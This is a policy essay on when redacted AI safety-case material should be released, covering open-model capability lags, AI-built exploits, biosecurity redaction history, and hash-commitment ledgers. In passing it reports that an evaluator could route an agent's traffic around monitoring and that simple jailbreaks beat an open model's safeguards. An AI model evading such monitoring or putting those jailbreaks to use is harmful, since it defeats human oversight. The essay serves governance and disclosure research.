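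None of the four levels sets a date for restoring material the developer has redacted, so a delayed release rule could be added to any of them. The proposal focuses on developers' internal use of AI, and its recommendations don't cover safeguards against biological misuse, though the method could apply to them. One METR evaluator spent three weeks testing Anthropic's monitoring of its AI agents and found that changing a single setting could route an agent's traffic around the monitoring. Evaluators who tested classifiers in the same way could raise such problems before a launch, when the developer could still act on them.

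### What critics need on launch day

A supporter of delayed release can meet much of the demand for early publication by withholding less. The table shows what the developer of the biology chat model could safely publish when it released the model, and what outside critics would still lack.

| Redaction | What the developer could publish at launch | What critics would still lack |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier's threshold | The shares of dangerous requests that get through and harmless ones that it blocks, at this setting and a stricter one | The cut-off itself |
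| The known weakness | The existence of a weakness, the share of such requests that get through, and the date of the planned fix | The type of request and the method |
| The biology test | The number of tasks, who wrote them, and the scores | The tasks and the model's answers |
| The judgement | The whole paragraph except one sentence | The exact role of the weakness in the decision |

The answer works for the threshold. Critics who prefer the stricter setting can argue for it before launch from the error rates alone, so little is lost by publishing the threshold a year later.

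There is no good reason to delay releasing the judgement paragraph. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case raised many of their best objections by reading the argument closely and asking what its terms meant. Readers of the biology chat model's safety case could examine the developer's reasons for accepting the risk in the same way, and they should be able to do so before launch.

The answer only partly works for the weakness. Someone who believes that no developer should launch a model with an unrepaired weakness in its safeguards needs to know only that one exists. But the developer may have launched because it thought few people would find the weakness, and a critic can't test that belief without the method. Publishing the method before the repair would help attackers. An outside tester would therefore have to judge how hard the weakness is to find, and publish that judgement in time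 for the decision.

Delay helps least with the biology test. The DeepMind reviewers could question whether the tests measured the right ability because they could see what the model had to do. Critics of the biology test would have only a score, and the most dangerous tasks might never come out. Only specialists who read the tasks in confidence could give the developer that kind of criticism before launch. The public could get at most the specialists' published opinion then on whether the tasks support the developer's claim.

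## Whether withheld misuse details become safe to publish, and how soon

Every rule for later release assumes that a withheld passage stops being dangerous at some point. Recent measurements in software give a rough idea of when that happens. Biology has far fewer measurements, and some of the evidence there suggests that waiting may not help.

### Measuring what is left of the danger

The danger of publishing a passage depends on what an attacker could do without it. A simple measure of the remaining hazard is therefore the help that the passage adds:

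remaining hazard = attempts × (success rate with the passage − success rate without it) × harm per success

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people a year try to get one dangerous answer out of the biology chat model, whose classifier has a known weakness. Without the withheld passage describing that weakness, 2% succeed, and with it 10% would, so publishing it would add 80 successes a year. In month 3 the developer retrains the classifier, and only 3% would now succeed using the passage, so publishing it would add 10. In month 8 another company releases a model that anyone can download and that gives the same answer to whoever asks. All 1,000 people now succeed without the passage, so publishing it would add no successes.

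Publishing the withheld passage became less hazardous when the developer replaced the safeguard, and again when the capability spread. The passage's age alone did not reduce the hazard in the months between. A release date is safe only if it falls after one of these changes, so it helps to know how soon they usually happen.

A withheld passage can also become more dangerous to publish over time. Suppose it describes a weakness in general terms, and in the first year only an expert could turn the description into a working method. If AI tools let anyone do this by the third year, people who have the passage will succeed more often. Publishing it is then more dangerous than before, unless the success rate of people without it has risen as much.

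### How quickly open models catch up

The easiest way to track the spread of capabilities is to compare closed models, which people can use only through the developer, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January.

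Epoch's researchers used an index that combines a model's scores on many benchmarks. For each day from January 1 to May 28, they took the best open-weight model then available and found the most recent date on which the leading model of the time was not significantly better. The lag was the number of days since that date. Because the scores are uncertain, they recalculated the index many times on resampled data, and counted an open model as having caught up with the leading model if it scored higher in at least 5% of the comparisons.

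That test is generous because it can treat two models as roughly level when their uncertainty ranges overlap. When Epoch required the open model's own score to be strictly higher, the average lag grew to six months. For example, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out on April 20, 2026 with a score of 151.6. That was above the 150.0 of OpenAI's GPT-5 from the previous August but below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November 18. Under the strict rule, Kimi K2.6 was therefore at least five months behind at release, but the generous rule can treat it as roughly level with Gemini 3 Pro because their ranges overlap.

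Epoch warns that even its longer figure may be too short. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their makers tune them harder for the public ones, and the leading companies don't always release their best models. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* compared public and private benchmarks and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also noted that some companies hosting open models may run them badly, which would lower the models' scores and make the gap look larger than it is.

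Attackers care more about particular skills than about average performance. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute tested two open models on 70 short cybersecurity tasks. The tasks covered four levels of difficulty, and each model had five attempts at each one. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a model released five months before it.

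AISI also tested the models on simulated company networks, where an attack takes many steps in sequence. GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI treats this comparison as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks, and they have no active defenders. Based on both tests, AISI estimated the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

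AISI said these results don't allow inferences about other capabilities. It also declined to predict whether open models would match the jump closed models made in April, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview.

Z.ai's open model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview on at least one test before the end of the summer. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported on August 14 that Z.ai would hold back the model's weights for two weeks because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) then tested the model for Anthropic and found, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, that it too could build complete exploits on its own. It succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts on a benchmark of browser flaws, against 56 of 410 for Mythos Preview, according to Kumari (2026) in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns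 put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so its view of how much this matters deserves some caution.

Other estimates put the lag in cyber skills at the upper end of AISI's range.

- Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 scored where the closed models had stood six to seven months earlier. The score comes from Epoch's cyber index. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* explains that this index combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test how well a model builds exploits.
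- Lyptus Research estimated a lag of 5.7 months from 291 tasks, as The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reported.

Government testers have also found that open models trail the leading ones. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable in cyber than the strongest closed American models. AISI and CAISI together tested Kimi K3, a later Moonshot model that beat GLM-5.2. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* described it as unable to manage the hardest levels of exploit development. These findings are consistent with a lag of about six months, because a model that far behind can be much weaker when the leading models improve quickly.

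An attacker also has to get a capable open model to help, which currently seems easy. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests with simple techniques, and AISI's testers met only occasional refusals from DeepSeek V4-Pro, which they overcame by asking again. An attacker who wants to run such a model at home has to wait longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the leading models within a year or less. An attacker with a modest budget can avoid that wait by renting larger machines.

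### Software secrets protect for less time

Mozilla has long delayed publishing details of bugs in its Firefox browser. It normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix, to protect people who are slow to update, according to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). In May 2026 it published a small sample early because of the interest in AI-found bugs and the urgency for other software projects.

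Keeping the report private helps only if attackers can't work out the flaw from the public fix. Doing so used to take time and rare skills. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 analysis in which attackers took a month or more after disclosure to exploit 16 of 25 flaws.

The same researchers, who work at Anthropic, gave six AI models 18 recent Firefox fixes but not the contents of the private bug reports. Mythos Preview could trigger the flaws behind 14 of the fixes, and turned eight into working exploits in about 12 hours. The first exploit took just under an hour. If the model had started when Mozilla published that fix, it would have finished 18 days before users got the update. On Windows, where it had no source code, it built full exploits for eight of 21 flaws at an average cost of about $2,000.

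Mythos Preview succeeded without the private reports, which shows that keeping some of them secret no longer gave much protection. A report usually includes a way to trigger the flaw, and the model found one itself for 14 of the 18 flaws. Secrecy may still have helped for the other four, and for the ten that the model could not turn into exploits. The researchers tested the browser's JavaScript engine on its own, and a real attack would need further steps.

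By October an open model could do something similar. Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had used fixes that had not yet reached Firefox users to build working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The Russian news report *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026) adds that each took between 12 and 48 hours, and that the researchers spent about $100,000 on Chrome without success.

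These results explain much of the dispute over the 90-day window, which Project Zero and Anthropic are shortening despite Marcus Hutchins's warning that maintainers will burn out. The figures on repairs support his side. In April, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws Anthropic had found. By early November, Anthropic knew of patches for about one in eight of those it had reported to maintainers. Aspen Digital likewise concluded that the new models had sped up the discovery of flaws but not their repair.

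People who want shorter deadlines focus on how often attackers would succeed without the report, a rate that AI is pushing up. Their critics focus on how often attackers succeed with it, which stays high until users have a patch. Each side is right about the software it has in mind. A shorter deadline does little harm if attackers would have found the flaw anyway, but its benefit depends on whether the maintainer can work faster. Melissa Hathaway, whose abstract Schneier (2026) posted in *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI*, wants sustained investment in automated repair, which would help where a deadline alone can't speed up the fix.

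The software results only partly apply to AI safeguards. When a maintainer fixes an open-source program, attackers can compare the published code with the old version to find the flaw. A developer that retrains a classifier on its own servers publishes nothing, so outsiders see only that the system now blocks a request it used to allow. Withholding a description of a classifier's weakness therefore probably gives more protection, and for longer, than withholding a bug report.

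### Biology has no patch

The best-known attempt to withhold dangerous biological details concerned H5N1 bird flu. In 2011 two research groups, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, made versions of the virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, and submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature*. In December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended publishing the conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the work.

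The redaction never took effect. In February 2012, participants at a World Health Organization meeting favoured publishing both papers in full, partly because nobody could quickly set up a way to share the missing details with the scientists who needed them. The researchers revised their papers, and in March the advisers accepted both revisions, unanimously for Kawaoka's and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. The papers came out in May and June, about half a year after the advice to redact them.

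Those six months gave people useful time to think, but they aren't evidence that biological details become safe with age. The hazard had not fallen, because the virus was the same and no new vaccine or treatment had made the information harmless. The advisers changed their assessment after the revised papers explained more clearly what the experiments had and hadn't shown, and they gave more weight to how the results could help people watching for dangerous strains. They still disagreed about Fouchier's paper, with twelve voting for it and six against after reading the same text.

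AI models have made expert knowledge easier to get. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models first reached the institute's PhD-level baseline on open-ended biology and chemistry questions in 2024 and have since exceeded it by up to 60%. If attackers can already get expert answers elsewhere, publishing a withheld answer helps them less.

However, a lack of information may not be what stops most attackers. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) describes a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence. Some could use AI models and the rest had only the internet. Only 5.2% of the AI group completed the core set of tasks, against 6.6% of the internet group, a difference well within chance.

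The AI group in the trial did better on four of the five individual tasks. In growing cells, 69% succeeded, against 55% of the other group, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Pooling the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect, and it doesn't show that AI was useless. The models tested are also more than a year old, and AI is progressing quickly.

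The trial suggests that a written answer from the chat model's biology test would have given little help to a beginner, who would probably have failed in the laboratory anyway. It could help a trained biologist who lacked one piece of information much more. AISI reports that models are increasingly able to give real-time help in the laboratory. This would let more people use a written answer, so publishing one could become more dangerous over time, whereas a sunset is based on the assumption that it becomes safer.

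### Whether a weakness outlives its classifier

A retired classifier's weakness may survive in its successor. Machine learning researchers have found for more than a decade that attacks often transfer between systems. Images altered to fool one neural network often fooled another trained on different data. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou and colleagues (2023) found that attacks developed on small open models also worked on commercial chatbots, although the success rate ranged from about 2% on one company's model to more than 80% on another's.

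Those tests targeted the refusals that developers train into a model, and most of the systems are long out of date. More recent tests by Fasano and colleagues found less transfer, since the simple attacks that defeated GLM-5.3 did not work on Claude models with their safeguards on. Neither set of tests compared a retired classifier with its successor. There is reason to expect more transfer between those, because a developer is likely to reuse the training data and the definition of what counts as dangerous. But the developer also knows about the weakness described in the withheld passage and will have trained the successor against it, so that weakness is less likely to survive than one nobody has noticed.

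The developer can find out whether a withheld method still works on its own systems by running it against the new classifier. If the method used to get 10% of requests through and now gets 2% through, while similar requests without it succeed 1% of the time in both cases, the method still adds one percentage point, down from nine.

### A 12-month sunset against the measured lags

Suppose the developer of the biology chat model promises to publish all four withheld passages after 12 months. If biology followed Epoch's general figures, an open model would match the chat model after four to six months, so the 12-month delay would leave at least six months to spare. But if public benchmarks understate the lag by almost a factor of two, a six-month lag would really be nearly 12 months, leaving almost no margin. AISI's warning against extending its cyber results also applies to biology.

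The margin is also misleading for the two passages about the classifier, because the developer will probably keep using that classifier to guard newer models. Suppose it launches a stronger model every five months behind the same classifier, and open models take six months to match each one. An open model matches the original in month 6 and its first successor in month 11. In month 12 the classifier is also guarding the model launched in month 10, which no open model matches until month 16. Someone who got past the classifier would gain a capability they couldn't get from an open model. As long as the developer keeps improving its models, these passages may stay harmful until it replaces the classifier, however widely older capabilities spread.

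| Redaction | What would lower the hazard | Measured timing | Position at month 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier's threshold | The developer retires the scoring scale | No measurement of how long classifiers stay in use | Safe if the scale is retired; otherwise some hazard remains |
| The known weakness | A fix that the successor keeps | No measurement of carry-over between a classifier and its successor | Safe if the method and its variants fail on retesting; other companies' classifiers are unknown |
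| The biology test | For the scores, nothing; for the tasks, the same answers becoming available elsewhere | No measurement of the open-model lag in biology; 4 to 6 months in general and 4 to 7 in cyber | Scores safe; tasks unknown |
| The judgement | For the sentence on the weakness, publication of the weakness | None needed | Safe from the first day, except that sentence |

The developer could fill the gap for biology at modest cost. Whenever a strong open-weight model comes out, it could run the withheld tasks on its own machines, with the model's safeguards removed, and publish the score and the date. Readers would learn how far open models lagged on this test without seeing the tasks. If an open model matched the chat model in month 9, the case for secrecy in month 12 would be much weaker. The developer would have evidence for asking for more time if none had come close.

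## Whether release dates are kept and the original record survives

When a developer commits to releasing withheld material after 12 months, the staff responsible may have left by then. The developer might miss the date, publish a passage that someone has edited since, or find that nobody kept a copy. Governments have decades of experience with these failures. The closest AI equivalent is the public ledger where Anthropic records the software flaws its models find, and it opened only in May 2026.

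### Deadlines for government secrets

When President Clinton introduced automatic declassification in April 1995, he gave agencies five years before it would apply to their 25-year-old records. In November 1999, he added 18 months for most records and three years for some of the more sensitive ones. President Bush then moved the date to the end of 2006. A record due to open in 2000 could therefore stay closed more than six years longer without anyone deciding that it still needed protection.

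Agencies declassified about a billion pages in the decade after Clinton's order, most of them before 2002, when they still expected the deadline to arrive soon. A deadline can apparently prompt agencies to declassify records for a while, even if it is later postponed.

The work never caught up, however. In December 2009 President Obama told the National Archives to clear a backlog of more than 400 million pages by the end of 2013. The US military still has a large backlog of paper records. Review doesn't always lead to release. The Information Security Oversight Office, the National Archives office that monitors the classification system, reported that agencies reviewed about 87 million pages in fiscal 2015 and declassified about 37 million.

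The appeals panel set up under the same rules has released additional text in roughly seven out of ten documents it ruled on, according to the office's cumulative figures since 1996. Those documents aren't a random sample, because people appeal when they suspect that an agency has withheld too much. But the agencies had already reviewed every one of them, usually twice, and had a chance to correct their mistakes. An AI developer reviewing its own redactions would probably make similar mistakes.

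Appeals to the panel have often waited years for a ruling. A historian studying the 1960s can tolerate that delay, but a three-year appeal over a safety case could easily last longer than the model is in use.

### The Kennedy assassination records

The President John F. Kennedy Assassination Records Collection Act of 1992 set stronger terms than ordinary declassification. Congress required agencies to send their assassination records to the National Archives and to open all of them in full by October 26, 2017. A record could be withheld after that date only if the President certified that its release would do identifiable harm, for example to intelligence operations, and that this harm outweighed the public interest. An independent board could order releases in the meantime, but it closed in 1998.

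On the due date, President Trump released about 2,900 records and gave agencies six more months to review the rest. In April 2018 he released about 19,000 more, many still with redactions, and set a new date of October 2021. President Biden then moved it to December 2022, citing the pandemic's effect on the agencies' reviews. He released about 13,000 records that month and postponed the release of a last group until June 2023.

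In June 2023 Biden certified that some passages should stay secret beyond that date. He also approved plans that tied their release to particular events rather than a date. Congress had given agencies 25 years' notice, and the agencies ended up helping to write the release triggers.

Trump ordered the release of the remaining Kennedy assassination records in January 2025, and the National Archives posted more than 60,000 pages that March. In the rush, the government published the Social Security numbers of living people. Reviewers could have prevented this by using the earlier extensions of the release deadline to separate private details from everything else.

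Most of the collection opened long before 2017, and by 2023 the National Archives counted about 99% of the records as public. The delays mainly affected the few passages that agencies most wanted to withhold. Withheld safety case material would resemble those passages, because a developer would already have published the less sensitive parts.

The 1992 act banned the destruction of assassination records, yet in January 1995 the Secret Service destroyed reports on its protection of Kennedy during some of his trips in the autumn of 1963. It did so while the review board was preparing to ask for more of the agency's records. In February 2025 the FBI announced that a new search had found about 2,400 records never before identified as related to the assassination. No complete list of the records existed in 1992, so nobody could have noticed that these were missing.

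### What Anthropic's ledger contains

Anthropic's ledger addresses the problem of the missing list. The company adds an entry for each flaw it has reported to a maintainer or plans to report, and each entry starts with a hash commitment, a short code computed from the secret details. On November 2, 2026, Anthropic listed 7,349 entries. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) breaks down the entries by status:

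- 4,866 reported to maintainers but not marked fixed;
- 217 marked fixed;
- 193 not yet reported;
- 1,654 duplicates of other findings;
- 419 withdrawn.

The breakdown comes from Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws. His *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) describes all 7,349 entries as "made public". That is too generous to Anthropic, because for most entries readers can see little more than a code, a status and a severity rating.

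Garrity counted repairs less generously, using only the 217 entries marked fixed. Anthropic's figure of 629 covers every reported flaw for which it knows the maintainer has released a patch, whether or not the maintainer replied. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared the two counts and pointed out that Garrity's gives a lower repair rate. Part of the gap could come from the delay between a patch and the publication of details, but a reader who relied on the ledger alone would still miss about two-thirds of the patches.

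Anthropic doesn't publish a total for the findings it has revealed. Its lists of public security advisories include just under 100 separate findings, but the true total is probably higher because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without issuing an advisory, and Anthropic can reveal a finding that never had one.

### How many findings are past their deadline

Garrity (2026) reported in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* on June 9, less than three weeks after the ledger opened, that ten findings had passed Anthropic's 90-day limit without being revealed and another 168 would reach it within 30 days. The ledger had not changed since it opened. Garrity sells competing vulnerability information and had been sceptical of Anthropic's claims from the start. But he was right that the following month would test the policy, and the ledger was not updated until late August.

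In November Anthropic acknowledged that the problem had continued. Its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) states that some high- and critical-severity flaws were past the 90-day deadline and still not public, but gives no number. Anthropic said it would publish the reports when the 30-day extension it had given maintainers ended.

Outsiders can only roughly estimate how many are overdue. When the dashboard opened on May 22, Anthropic had reported 1,596 findings, and by August 20 all of those reports were at least 90 days old. According to Garrity, people had checked 467 of them first. The other 1,129 went straight to maintainers who asked for unchecked reports, and Anthropic may not apply the same deadline to them. Even if all 217 entries marked fixed came from the 467, 250 would remain. Some of those were probably withdrawn or duplicates, and others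 may have had extensions. But reports sent between late May and early August would also have been overdue by November, so the total could be in the tens or the hundreds.

The extra 30 days lengthen an already long wait for the oldest reports. If Anthropic reported a serious flaw on May 22 and the maintainer never fixed it, the deadline was August 20. A further 30 days from November 16 would end on December 16, 208 days after the report.

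There may be good reasons for the delay, and Anthropic's policy allows it to move deadlines. But Anthropic announced this extension about three months after the first large group of deadlines had passed. Someone reading the ledger in September would not have known whether a finding was late, extended or forgotten.

The ledger's design makes it hard to check whether release dates are kept. Once Anthropic has sent a report, the entry gives the dates of discovery and commitment but not the date of the report, which starts the 90 days. If each entry also gave the due date and any extension, anyone could count the overdue findings.

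The dates Anthropic does publish can also be unreliable. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that the "public reveal date" on an entry didn't match the day the details appeared, because Anthropic had updated the ledger in only two large batches. Readers who rely on those dates could conclude that Anthropic published a finding on time when it was weeks late. Anthropic also can't reliably meet a 30-day deadline if it updates the ledger only every few weeks or months.

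An AI developer would have far fewer safety case redactions to track than Anthropic has flaws in other people's software. But Anthropic's deadlines for releasing text about those flaws slipped even though it had announced them publicly, and a developer would have less reason to hurry with text about its own mistakes.

### How a hash commitment works

A hash function turns a text of any length into a code of fixed length. The same text always produces the same code, and changing a single comma produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from the code, or to write a second text with the same code. A developer can therefore publish the code today and the text in a year, and readers can check that the text hasn't changed.

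Anthropic uses a function called SHA-3-512, whose codes are 128 characters long when written in the usual way. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains what goes into each one. Anthropic assembles the finding's details into a structured file with:

- an identifier, the name of the software project, and the times when Anthropic created the record and found the flaw;
- a title, the type of flaw, and where it sits in which version of the code;
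- the severity ratings from Claude and from the outside security firm that reviewed the finding;
- a description, the technical details and the steps for reproducing the flaw;
- a separate hash of the working demonstration of the flaw.

The last item commits Anthropic to a particular working attack without putting the attack in the file, so the company can later publish the file and still withhold the attack. A developer could do the same with a jailbreak by publishing its description on the due date and committing separately to the examples.

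The file has to follow a strict format, with its fields in a fixed order and no spaces between its parts. Otherwise two copies with identical content but different spacing would have different hashes, and an honest developer would fail its own check. Anthropic records a field as empty if it didn't know or didn't commit the value.

What readers can see depends on the stage the finding has reached.

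| Stage | What Anthropic shows |
|---|---|
| It has not yet told the maintainer | The hash and the commitment date |
| It has sent the report | Also the status, the severity ratings and the discovery date |
| The disclosure window has closed | Also the identifier, the project, the type of flaw and a card with the full file |
| It withdraws a finding before revealing it | The hash and the commitment date, struck through |
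| It withdraws a finding after revealing it | The full card, with the date of withdrawal and, where recorded, the reason |
| It clears a reveal after publication | The hash and the identifiers, but neither the report nor the file |

To check a card, a reader downloads the file, runs it through a free SHA-3-512 program and compares the result with the hash in the ledger. If the two match, the file is the one Anthropic committed to. If the outside firm has since revised its severity rating, the card gives the new rating beside the original, so later corrections don't break the check.

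The last row of the table allows Anthropic to remove something it has already revealed. The company replaces the card with a page that withholds both the text and the file, because the file is the withdrawn report. Later readers can no longer check anything. But Anthropic promises never to remove a hash, so someone who saved the file before the withdrawal can still prove that their copy is authentic.

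A developer might need the same power over a safety case, for example if a specialist noticed a week after publication that a passage was more dangerous than anyone had thought. But the developer could also use it to remove a passage that was merely embarrassing. Requiring an outsider to approve each removal would limit this abuse, although copies would probably already be circulating in either case.

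### Committing to a withheld safety case passage

The developer of the biology chat model could commit to the text of its four redactions by printing a hash of each in the published safety case. Each hash would appear where the text is missing, beside the reason for the redaction and the date it ends. When the developer later releases a passage, readers would compute its hash and compare it with the one in their original copy.

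A plain hash published on the first day would give away the classifier's threshold while the developer believed it was still secret. Suppose the withheld sentence is "The classifier blocks any exchange that scores above 0.731." An attacker who guesses the wording needs to try only the 1,001 values from 0.000 to 1.000, hashing the sentence with each one until the result matches the published hash. Testing 1,000 different phrasings would take about a million attempts, which an ordinary laptop can finish in seconds.

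The same attack works on the biology test scores. The model could have solved anywhere from 0 to 24 tasks, so there are only 25 possible scores.

The developer can prevent guessing by adding a long random value to the passage before hashing it. Thirty-two random bytes have about 10<sup>77</sup> possible values, far too many for anyone to try. The developer stores the random value with the passage and publishes both on the release date, so that readers can recompute the hash. Each passage needs its own value, because otherwise releasing the first passage would expose all the others to guessing.

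The fields that Anthropic lists for its software findings don't include a random value. This matters less for a software flaw, because a file with several paragraphs of technical detail is practically impossible to guess word for word, and the identifier stays hidden until the reveal. But someone who obtained a leaked copy of the file could hash it, find the match in the ledger and prove to a buyer that it was genuine. A random value stored separately would prevent this, much as the US rules on nuclear secrets stop officials from confirming leaked information.

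With random padding, a developer that loses the random value can no longer prove that a passage is the original, even if the passage survives. A developer that altered the text could also claim to have lost the value. The rule should therefore treat a missing value as a failure to release the passage, and an outside party should hold a copy of the value.

### What a matching hash proves

A matching hash proves that the text is the same as the one the developer hashed, but not when the developer hashed it. Anthropic notes that the commitment date in its ledger comes from its own records and can be earlier than the date on which it computed the hash or first listed it. An outsider can establish only the first day on which somebody other than the developer saw the hash. If thousands of people download a safety case on launch day, their copies establish that date because they contain the hash.

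A match also doesn't show that the text is true. The 419 withdrawn entries in the ledger include findings that Anthropic retracted, and the hashes of those findings are still valid. An entry can also be withdrawn because someone edited its details, which produces a new hash and a new entry. If the developer of the biology chat model had understated how often its classifier fails, a match a year later would show only that the developer hadn't changed the claim.

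Checking that the record is complete is harder still. A hash covers only what the developer put in the file. If two testers objected to the launch and the developer left their objections out of the judgement paragraph, the paragraph would still pass the check. The developer could also omit a weakness from the safety case altogether, leaving no gap, no hash and nothing to release. Omissions can happen without any intent to deceive, as with the 2,400 Kennedy records that the FBI overlooked.

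A dishonest developer could also write a frank and a flattering version of the same passage, publish a hash for each in a long ledger, and later reveal only the flattering one. Printing exactly one hash at each redaction prevents this. Developers sometimes have honest reasons to correct a withheld passage, so a rule for replacements would be necessary too. The old hash should stay in place beside the new one, with a date and a reason, and the developer should eventually release both versions.

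Outside reviewers could make the commitments much stronger with very little extra work. METR has read passages that Anthropic removed from its public Risk Reports. If such a reviewer hashed the text it was given and confirmed that the result matched the published hash, readers would know that the text eventually released would be the one the reviewer had assessed. The reviewer could also say whether the passage seemed accurate and complete, which a hash cannot show.

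A hash doesn't force anyone to publish. The ten findings that Garrity counted in June had passed their deadline with their hashes intact, and would have stayed secret until Anthropic released them. The hash does make it harder to pretend there was never anything to release, as long as someone has a list of the gaps.

### How long developers have to keep the full text

A hash can't restore the original if the developer deletes it. Companies routinely delete old documents, and they may be more eager to do so when the documents could be used against them in court. They can also lose documents when they merge, go bankrupt or change software. A promise to publish in three years is worth little unless the developer must also keep the text for at least that long.

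California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, lets developers of the most advanced models redact the documents it requires them to publish, to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. A developer that does so must keep the unredacted information for five years. It must also describe the character of the redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy allows.

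A five-year retention period is long enough for a 12-month sunset, or for a schedule with limits at 24 and 36 months. It is too short for the dangerous tasks in the biology test. If a panel renewed their secrecy every year from 2027, the developer could lawfully delete the tasks in 2032, and the panel might decide in 2033 that they were safe to publish when no copy remained. A duty to keep each passage until some time after its release would prevent this.

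SB 53 also covers less than a full safety case. It applies to the documents it requires, mainly a developer's safety framework and a report for each new model. The largest developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk in those reports, but they don't have to publish the assessments in full. A developer could arguably treat a longer safety case, or the test records behind it, as outside the rule. The law doesn't set a date for making the retained text public.

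The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, has a longer retention period. Companies can sign the code voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter commits signatories to keep documentation of their model evaluations and safeguards for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, and Meta refused.

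The European period starts when the model goes on the market, a date outsiders can easily establish. SB 53 doesn't specify when its five years begin, though the natural reading is that they begin when the developer publishes the redacted document. Neither law requires developers to commit to a hash of the original, so a court or regulator that demanded the document in year four would have to trust the developer's copy unless it already had one.

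### What deposit with a regulator would add

Under the European code, signatories must give the EU's AI Office a full safety report on each model covered by the chapter, normally by the time they release it, and can redact only what national security law requires them to. They may remove sensitive material from any summary they publish. So for some models a government office can already read text that the public can't, but the code doesn't require the office to publish the removed material later.

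The developer can't lose or alter a deposited copy, as it could a retained one, and the deposited copy survives the developer's bankruptcy. The date of deposit is also an official record that the text existed by then. With both the full text and the published version, the regulator could check on the first day that each hash matches and that each gap in the public copy corresponds to a passage in the full one.

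A serious drawback of deposit is that one office would hold the most dangerous passages from every developer. A thief who broke in would get all the biology test tasks and every known weakness in the industry's classifiers. Developers could reduce the risk by depositing encrypted files and giving the key to someone else, such as the panel that hears appeals, but then the regulator couldn't read the files to check them on arrival. A sensible compromise would be for the regulator to read most passages in full and hold only the biology tasks encrypted, after specialists had inspected them on the developer's premises.

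A depositary doesn't keep release dates any better than a developer unless it has to. The National Archives held the Kennedy records for years before 2017 and had no reason of its own to hide them, but they still came out late because the law allowed the President to postpone their release and agencies kept asking him to. For safety cases, the law or contract behind the deposit would need to oblige the depositary to publish each passage on its due date unless the appeals panel had exempted that passage.

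## Whether late publication still holds anyone to account for a deployment

Suppose the developer of the biology chat model publishes its four passages on the promised day, and every hash matches. The public can now read what the developer knew at launch and why it went ahead. Retrospective accountability means making decision makers answer for a choice once its reasons are public, so it also requires someone who can act on what they read.

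### Secrecy that ends

Political theorists have debated this problem in government. In *Democratic Secrecy*, Thompson (1999) described a dilemma in which citizens can't hold officials to account for a policy without knowing about it, but some policies that citizens want would fail if everyone knew about them.

Thompson considered two ways of easing the conflict. Officials can keep a policy secret while it is running and disclose it afterwards, so that citizens can still judge it. Or citizens can debate a type of secret policy in general terms beforehand. For example, they can decide whether the police may use unmarked cars without knowing which cars those are.

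He also set the condition that officials must justify the decision to keep something secret in a process that isn't itself secret. In his terms, first-order secrecy about a policy requires second-order publicity about the secrecy. A time limit doesn't meet that condition by itself. An official who picks the date alone can choose one after her retirement, and citizens who don't know a secret exists can't ask when it ends.

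Anthropic's redaction rules partly meet that standard. The public learns where each redaction is, but insiders decide what to cut, and their published reasons may be too general to dispute. A release date would add the missing time limit, and an appeals panel would let people challenge the redactions.

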